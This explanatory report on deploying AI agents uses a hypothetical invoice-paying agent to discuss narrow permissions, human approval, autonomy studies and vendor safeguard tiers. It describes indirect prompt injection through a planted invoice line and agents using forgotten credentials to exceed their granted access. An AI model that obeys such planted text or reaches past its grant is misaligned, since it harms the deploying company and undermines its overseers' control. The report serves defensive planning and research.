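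The harness controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a terminal and a payment credential, it might contact the accounting system directly. A limit in the credential would still apply, because the accounting system enforces it. The harness, however, can take the history of the run into account. For example, it could block outgoing email once the agent has opened a document from outside the company. The accounting system cannot apply such a rule because it has no record of what the agent has read.

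Network limits and isolated machines are most useful against actions that nobody foresaw. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can run code and commands without touching the rest of the computer. However, a sandbox does not protect the systems the agent needs to reach for its work. For example, a sandboxed agent with a valid payment token can still pay the wrong supplier.

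The company should still write the limit into the prompt, because a model given the rule will waste less time attempting payments that the system would reject. A prompt can also cover judgments that are hard to code, such as when a mismatch looks odd enough to mention to the clerk.

### Why prompt injection calls for narrow permissions

A supplier who hides instructions for an agent in an invoice is using indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Both can work because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of its prompt carry authority. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, but a model that has resisted every known attack may still fail against one that is worded differently.

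The accounting system cannot detect the attack by checking the credential, and stronger proof of identity wouldn't help. The token is genuine, the request really comes from the agent, and the agent is allowed to make that kind of payment. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with real authority that an outsider has tricked into misusing it.

The company can still limit what the attacker gains. With a broad token, a planted line in an invoice might lead the agent to replace a supplier's bank details and then pay several invoices into the new account. If the token covers only one payment, to the bank account on file, for the amount of an open purchase order, the same trick can at most get the supplier paid for an order the company placed, perhaps before the goods have arrived.

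Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage once it has occurred. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to give agents least privilege and to assume that attackers will get in. That assumption is the sounder basis for a deployer's planning, because a deployer can test whether a token rejects a large payment but cannot test every sentence that an attacker might write.

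An agent can stay within narrow permissions and still take the wrong action. A reader commenting on NIST's post points out that every authorisation can be valid while the run as a whole departs from what the user intended. The invoice agent might pay an approved supplier a permitted amount for goods that never arrived, and every check on its identity and scope would pass. To catch this, the company needs to check the facts, for example against a delivery record.

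### Granted access and effective access

An agent's effective access, meaning everything it can actually reach, may be much larger than the access a company grants it. The gap usually comes from credentials that someone has left where the agent can use them.

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a folder of invoices, a narrow payment token and a terminal on the clerk's computer. An old project folder on that computer contains a settings file with a key to the supplier database, and the key includes the right to change records. A log in the database contains the password to the company's file server. The agent's effective access now includes both the database and the file server, though the company approved neither.

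A reviewer can estimate an agent's effective access by following the same chain. She starts with the access the company granted and lists every file, setting and log the agent can read there. She then adds each system that a credential in those places would open, and repeats the search in the new systems until she finds nothing more. The list should include the harness's own settings, because an agent that can edit its permission rules can give itself more access.

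Such leftovers are not unusual. According to NIST, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, reports in its survey announcement *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) that organisations have indefinitely paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. Many of those pilots left working credentials behind.

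An agent can start using these credentials without an attacker's involvement. NIST warns that an agent may try several paths to its goal, and that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain further rights. Agents went beyond their intended access in several incidents in 2026. If the invoice agent lacks permission to look up a delivery but finds a key to the delivery database, the model may treat using it as an ordinary way to finish the task.

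Restricting the agent's own token doesn't stop the agent from using the key in the old project folder. To prevent that, the company has to delete the key or move the agent to a machine that never contained it. Short expiry times also help, because the agent can't use an expired token even if it finds one.

### The invoice agent's largest loss

A deployer can roughly estimate the most money a bad run could lose by multiplying the largest payment the agent can make, the number of payments it can make in an hour, and the hours until somebody notices and stops it. Suppose a hypothetical agent can make 25 payments an hour. If the company allows payments of up to $5,000 and takes three hours to notice and stop a problem, the largest loss is $5,000 × 25 × 3 = $375,000. Lowering the cap to $2,500 and the response time to one hour reduces the largest loss to $2,500 × 25 × 1 = $62,500.

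| | Company notices after 3 hours | Company notices after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of up to $5,000 | $375,000 | $125,000 |
| Payments of up to $2,500 | $187,500 | $62,500 |

Faster detection helps more here than the lower cap, because it cuts the loss to a third, while the cap only halves it. The calculation assumes that every payment is wrong and as large as the cap permits, and that the company recovers nothing, so most bad runs would cost far less. The calculation also leaves out other harm, such as leaked prices.

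The agent normally makes 25 payments an hour, but nothing so far prevents it from going faster. If a faulty agent could enter 250 an hour, the first figure would rise to $3.75 million. The accounting system therefore has to enforce the 25-an-hour rate, which also limits what the agent can gain by splitting a large payment into small ones. A ceiling on the hourly total might work better still. The agent normally pays out about $50,000 an hour, so a $60,000 ceiling would reduce the three-hour loss to $180,000 even with the $5,000 cap, though it would sometimes delay legitimate payments in a busy hour.

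Tighter limits create more work for people. Suppose that 8 of the 200 daily invoices exceed $5,000 and 30 exceed $2,500. With the lower cap, the clerk handles 22 more invoices a day, which takes 110 minutes at five minutes each. If hourly checks on the agent add 50 minutes, the extra work totals 160 minutes a day. At $45 an hour, this costs $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 working days. The tighter limits reduce the largest loss by $312,500, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one such worst case about every ten years. If typical failures are smaller, the limits would need to prevent them more often to justify the cost.

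Detection within an hour would be fast by current standards. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the security firm Trellix of 600 chief information security officers, who said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. These figures cover incidents caused by employees as well as agents, so they may be a poor guide to a payment agent with its own alarms. If detection did take seven hours, though, the company with the $5,000 cap could lose $875,000 before anyone began to respond. In the Cequence Security survey, which asked about agents specifically, 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps.

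### What organisations say they do

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports that 70% of organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes. The figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio, which published the survey, sells software for containing security breaches.

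The 70% figure includes organisations that have dropped approval only for some minor decisions, so it does not mean that 70% let agents act without sign-off in general. Only about three in ten would let an agent do riskier work unchecked, such as running a security investigation or changing a live production system.

Answers about oversight also depend heavily on the question's wording. When Illumio asked about visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% said they had it, while 49% could audit every action. Salt Labs, part of another security vendor, applied a stricter test in a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that only 12.5% could consistently trace the complete path of every agent from instruction to outcome.

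In Cequence's survey, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they granted least-privilege access, and 34% said they checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions.

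Most of these surveys come from companies that sell products to address the problem, and all of them rely on what respondents say about their own organisations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between respondents' general confidence and their answers to specific questions is more believable, because the same people answered both in a single survey.

### The case for broad access

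Illumio's respondents mostly agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. The limit of two will have led some respondents to leave out controls they use. Still, in Zorz's article, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara offers a plausible explanation for the low figure, which is that it is hard to define what a new agent should be able to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. According to Nandakumara, organisations plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

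The argument for this reluctance is that an agent is useful partly because it can deal with situations its deployer did not list. If an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, the explanation may be in a delivery record, an old email or a contract. An agent with access to all three might resolve the mismatch in a minute, but without access to any of them it hands the invoice to the clerk, who then does the work the company bought the agent to do. If the agent instead asks her for permission at every step, she may begin to approve requests without reading them, a risk that NIST also raises.

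The usual solution is to grant access for each task. The agent starts with little access, requests what the current task requires and loses the extra access when the task ends. In comments to NIST, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition argue that people should be able to authorise an agent for a specific task without giving it broad access or exposing their own credentials. Narrow access need not mean constant interruptions, because a program can approve routine requests by rule and pass only the unusual ones to a person.

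This only works if the decision rests on something other than the agent's own explanation. An agent influenced by a planted instruction can request the access the attacker wants and give a convincing reason for it. The program should therefore check facts the agent cannot change, such as whether the supplier has an open order. Somebody also has to write and maintain these rules, which is the work organisations were trying to avoid when they granted broad access.

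None of these surveys measured how many tasks stall under narrow access, or how many errors broad access causes in the same work, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. It probably varies a great deal. A programming agent tracing an unfamiliar fault may need to look almost anywhere, so its deployer might reasonably grant it broad read access but narrow write access. The case for giving the invoice agent broad access is much weaker. An open purchase order already gives the supplier and the amount, so the accounting system can use that record to grant permission for each payment, without asking the clerk or relying on the model's judgement.

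## Human approval and how much freedom users grant

Some questions about an invoice are hard to turn into a rule that an accounting system can check, such as whether to accept a supplier's unexpected freight charge or new bank details sent by email. The deployer decides which of the agent's actions must wait for the clerk's approval.

### Four approval settings

Deployers mostly choose between four settings, and they can combine them in one agent.

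| Setting | With the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every action | The clerk approves each tool call, even opening a file | She gets so many requests that she stops reading them |
| Confirm by risk or amount | She approves payments above $5,000 and any change of bank details | A harmful action that looks ordinary goes through |
| Review afterwards | The agent pays, and she checks the list at the end of the day | The company may not recover a wrong payment |
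| Auto-approve, with the power to interrupt | The agent runs without asking, and she can stop it | She has to notice the problem in time |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises matching the setting to the impact of the action. Low-risk steps may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact ones generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also favours drafts, dry runs and other steps that people can undo. The invoice agent could queue its payments for the bank to release at 5 p.m. The clerk could cancel any of them until then, which would make a later review almost as safe as prior approval.

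An approval request can also let the person change the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", the person accepts or rejects the proposed action. With "return of control", the person can correct inputs, such as a wrong amount, or add context before the action runs.

Some products let users turn one approval into a standing rule by clicking "don't ask again". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an earlier system, Janus, that generalised from single decisions in this way. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one. If a clerk tells an agent to stop asking about a supplier she trusts, the rule may still apply after someone changes that supplier's bank details.

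### The clerk's workload

Suppose the agent makes six tool calls per invoice, such as opening the file, finding the purchase order and entering the payment. If the clerk confirms every call, at 20 seconds each, the day's 200 invoices take her 200 × 6 × 20 = 24,000 seconds, or 6 hours 40 minutes. Handling them herself at five minutes each would take 16 hours 40 minutes, so the company still saves labour, but she spends nearly her whole day approving calls.

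If she instead reviews only 10 unusual payments, perhaps the eight above $5,000 and two to suppliers with new bank details, the work takes 20 minutes at two minutes each. Reviewing a payment takes her as long as reviewing the six separate calls would have, but she sees the whole payment at once.

Nobody then looks at the other 190 payments, so it would help to check a random sample of them. Checking 10 a day takes the clerk another 20 minutes. If the agent gets 5% of ordinary payments wrong and she recognises every error she sees, she has about a 40% chance of finding one on the first day and over 90% within five days. A sample is much more likely to catch an error that the agent keeps repeating than a single fraud.

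Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired to compare a system that sends five actions a day for review with one that sends five hundred. In the model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes a careless approval more likely, so the second system has the worse outcome. The model supports the general point but doesn't show how many requests the company's clerk can handle.

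### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people give agents in ordinary use. Anthropic analysed whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link the calls into sessions, so it judged each call separately.

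Claude Code users granted more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

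Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users interrupt more often because they supervise differently. Newcomers who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The data also can't show how much users missed, since people interrupt only when they notice something.

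The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and the growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Claude also limited its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

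In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. This involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up 0.8% of all actions.

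These figures have serious limits. They cover one company's models, nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, and Claude assigned the labels. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was involved. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff might review the agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

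Judging calls one at a time also misses harmful combinations, such as reading confidential prices and then emailing them to someone outside the company. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have come from security tests. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions, and the study doesn't include a count of how many were mistakes.

### Could the models handle more autonomy?

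Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas Anthropic would expect jumps when new models came out if capability alone determined autonomy. But Anthropic acknowledges that growth would also be steady if the product kept improving or users kept bringing larger tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled, so the measure seems to depend heavily on who is using the product.

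Anthropic also points to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers measure different things, because METR's is the time a person would need and the other is the time Claude ran. A model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for an agent that pays invoices.

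The best evidence comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, its success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and both the models and the product changed over the period. The result suggests that better agents need less help, but it doesn't show that a given model would have done as well with less supervision.

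Testing that would require giving the same agent more freedom in some randomly chosen sessions than in others and counting the errors. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions by researchers outside Anthropic, offers a rougher comparison. Code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines when people left all the writing to the agent, 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together, and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The extra freedom may not have caused the whole difference, since people who leave everything to an agent may be less careful or less skilled to begin with. Still, the gap is large, and Anthropic's study has no comparable count of errors. Its data show that users chose to grant more autonomy, which is much weaker evidence that the models could handle it safely.

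### Model, user and product

Anthropic also claims that the model, the user and the product jointly produce an agent's autonomy. If the clerk turns on auto-approve, the agent may still stop to ask about an invoice that doesn't match, because its developer trained it to ask when unsure. But if the product runs overnight with nobody to answer, the agent has to guess or give up. The model and the clerk's choice are the same in both cases, but the agent acts more independently at night.

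This claim is more convincing than the overhang. It explains why testing a model before release cannot show how autonomously it will act. But it doesn't treat the deployer as separate from the user. A company's administrator can set Claude Code's starting mode for all employees, so the individual user's trust in the agent may matter less than company policy.

A product's default settings also affect how much freedom users grant, and Claude Code's default changed in 2026. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve actions unless they chose otherwise, so some of the rise in auto-approve may have come from users changing a setting they disliked. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which a program checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies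 as dangerous. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide. Users who never change the settings now grant the agent more freedom than they did in February.

Many users had already stopped relying on permission prompts. The August announcement reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see, compared with 93% in an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most single commands are probably safe, but people seem to engage more with decisions about the direction of the work.

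Other usage data fit this division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from someone who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, so most of their corrections came after the agent had finished a turn.

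*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. By May, 70.2% of sampled individual users had made at least one request estimated to take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. These estimates of task size don't measure how closely anyone supervised the work.

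Personal habit also affects how much autonomy users grant. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that the autonomy they gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities. It recommends that teams agree on permissions. Otherwise, two clerks in the same accounts department might supervise the same agent very differently, for reasons unrelated to the work.

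### How often reviewers catch errors

Anthropic's August announcement includes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's program blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

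Only six testers refused a command that the program allowed, so adding the testers' review after the program's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may have clicked more freely than they would at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a result that favoured its new default. In a blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that 11% of the commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

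A careful reviewer might well do better than the program. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the program missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic also called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The August experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

Dangerous commands are at least visible in the prompt, but many errors are not. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts were wrong. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and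 believed this, although the cart held only two.

The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

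*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 participants as they checked agents' work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A deployer therefore learns little about how well users oversee an agent by asking them whether they feel in control.

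The wording of approval prompts can also make review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Auto-approve played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt may show the short command that runs a script but not that the script deletes files. For the invoice agent, a request that reads "pay $1,900 to a bank account added yesterday" gives the clerk much more useful information than a supplier number and an amount.

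Supervision does sometimes help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into accepting terms they had not read. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent. They often avoided the tricks by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But several said their attention had narrowed, and eight missed some of the agent's actions while switching between its written plan and the live screen.

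### The dispute over mandatory approval

In its February study, Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action. Experienced users move away from doing this, so a mandate would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic says rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The EU's human-oversight duty for high-risk systems also emphasises both abilities.

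Experienced users may abandon a check because it is tedious, so their behaviour is weak evidence that the check is useless. The experiment with dangerous commands is stronger evidence for Anthropic's argument. Other companies take a similar view, although all of them sell agents and would benefit from lighter rules. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft told NIST that human reviewers should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and Perplexity also named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

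*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risks of giving up control. It sorts systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program, at the third it chooses how to call a function, and at the fourth it chooses which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

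Mitchell and colleagues argue that at lower levels of autonomy, a developer controls which code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders, but that an agent that writes its own code can create a breach no developer foresaw. They assessed how greater autonomy affects a list of values, and found that it can make agents more helpful and efficient but increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They see no clear benefit in removing human control completely, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some of it.

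The weak point is the boundary of the top level. Coding agents write and run new code all the time, so this level seems to include many products already in use, but the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" narrows it considerably. An agent that can write any script, but whose token caps its payments, would presumably count as semi-autonomous even if it never asked for approval. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that constraints fail, for instance when an agent finds a forgotten password. Their paper analyses published claims and earlier research, and doesn't compare how often agents at different levels cause harm.

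Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues want people to approve every action. They disagree more about what a deployer must prove before removing a human check. Anthropic thinks it is too early to mandate particular forms of oversight, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers to first verify that an agent cannot override the limits people have set.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are as critical of current approval prompts as Anthropic is. In a later position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. A clerk who only approves payments may forget how to reconcile an invoice, and then fail to recognise a bad one. If developers also train agents on her approvals, the training may reward summaries that are easy to approve over ones that help her find mistakes.

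They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but their evidence for lasting harm is weaker. It rests partly on developers' own accounts, on research into older kinds of automation, and on an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

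Their remedies go beyond prompts to include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The invoice company could add two false invoices a week to the clerk's queue, with the payment step disabled, and count how many she stops. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to rate their staff. But the test would directly measure whether a particular person can still catch a particular agent's mistakes, and neither side of the dispute currently has such a measure.

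## Safeguards: who can relax them, and what changes

The clerk's approval is a check that her own company sets up and can remove. Other safeguards come with the model, and the developer decides how strict they are. A deployer that wants looser ones usually has to apply for them.

### Five layers

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. This tendency becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs and can block them, so a developer can tighten or loosen them without retraining the model. Monitoring follows an account or an agent across many requests. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that it can catch attackers who split an operation into steps that each look harmless. Account checks establish who a customer is, and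 rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given period.

Who controls each layer depends on how the deployer gets the model.

| Layer | Developer's own service | Cloud reseller | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer | Deployer, who can retrain the model |
| Classifiers | Developer, who may let vetted customers switch to a looser setting | Usually the developer, if the reseller's platform supports the looser setting | Deployer, if it runs any |
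| Monitoring | Developer, sometimes shared with the customer | Depends on what data the platform passes on | Deployer |
| Account checks | Developer | Reseller for the cloud account, developer for vetted access | Nobody, once the deployer has a copy |
| Rate limits | Developer | Reseller and developer | Deployer, within what its hardware can do |

Resellers' influence comes mostly from what their software supports. Anthropic's program for security professionals requires human review of automated safety flags by default, which Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Bedrock customers can therefore join only if they already have an exemption from data retention. On one of Google's platforms, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

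Deployers can add their own layers of safeguards. Users can choose a mode that bypasses the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, but they can't choose to bypass one that the developer runs on its own servers.

### One model under two names

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two configurations. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, states that the two have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 of both, released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

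Fable's classifiers block requests for penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses), exploit writing (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and most biology research. Another model answers the blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A different model may therefore handle part of an agent's run, so a deployer that tested the agent on Fable has not tested that part.

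Users can at least see when this happens. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would silently alter requests about developing frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. With a hidden safeguard like this, a deployer could not tell whether a poor result came from the model, the harness or the developer's intervention.

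Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities through a narrower tool, Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to enterprise customers outside the vetting program. These customers can use the stronger model for this one defensive job but cannot direct it freely.

### Who qualifies for looser safeguards

The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which cover several Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

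| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | User limit | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least weekly |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
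| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | Also single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. A company's own red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities, and leaves the biology safeguards in place. By default, customers may use the program only for their own security and need separate approval to serve clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

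An October edition of the same page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, gave reasons for turning organisations away. For example, Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because there is a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals of defensive work on several less capable models. Individuals can apply for it if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Daybreak Red, which is for organisations, also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber.

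According to OpenAI, a Blue user can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation with Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. All of this access is for internal use, and some safeguards stay on even with Red approval.

### The switch inside the company

The developer's approval usually does not loosen any safeguards until an administrator assigns the access. The administrator's choices then determine which agents run with it.

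Suppose the company with the invoice agent also has a small security team that qualifies for Defense Access. On Anthropic's Team plan, it applies to every user, so the accounts clerk would also get looser cyber safeguards, which she doesn't need. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator can assign it only to the security team's role. Anthropic advises companies to treat each grant like any other privileged access, which applies the principle of least privilege to safeguards.

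OpenAI also lets users decide request by request. In its Codex app, an approved user has to turn on a Daybreak switch that is off by default. The defaults have been less cautious for programs that call the models directly. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, if a request from an enabled project does not specify a setting, older models use the loosest one available to it, while models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards use standard safeguards. The new default is better for agents, because a programmer who forgets the setting will see a refusal and can correct it, whereas nobody may notice that an agent is running with looser safeguards than it needs.

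### Who watches afterwards

By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Many companies object to storing confidential prompts with a supplier. In response, Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on 23 November 2026.

Under this system, the records stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across requests and opens a case when it finds one. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives only data about the case, such as the type of harm, and cannot read the prompts or responses.

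This arrangement is well suited to catching misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that some attackers work through stolen customer accounts, and the customer is well placed to recognise activity that none of its staff started. The arrangement is weaker if the customer itself misuses the model, since it then reviews its own conduct. The metadata might still reveal a suspicious pattern, but Anthropic would have to investigate without the transcripts.

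### The same model with and without the safeguards

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a difference in their scores on the same test shows how much the safeguards lower performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The second gap is too small to mean much, since Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it had tested earlier.

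So with the safeguards on, Fable lost about one coding task in twenty and almost nothing in the scientific work. It would probably have lost more if it had simply refused, because Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that the classifiers blocked. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic instead gave Fable zero for each task on which the safeguards intervened, so scores on different benchmarks reflect different penalties.

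These gaps measure the burden on legitimate work and provide little evidence about protection. Estimating protection would require comparing how often Fable and Mythos complete harmful tasks. The two cybersecurity benchmarks on Anthropic's product page have scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. Anthropic did commission outside testers to try to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and it reported no failure that it rated critical. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic chose the testers and defined what counts as critical.

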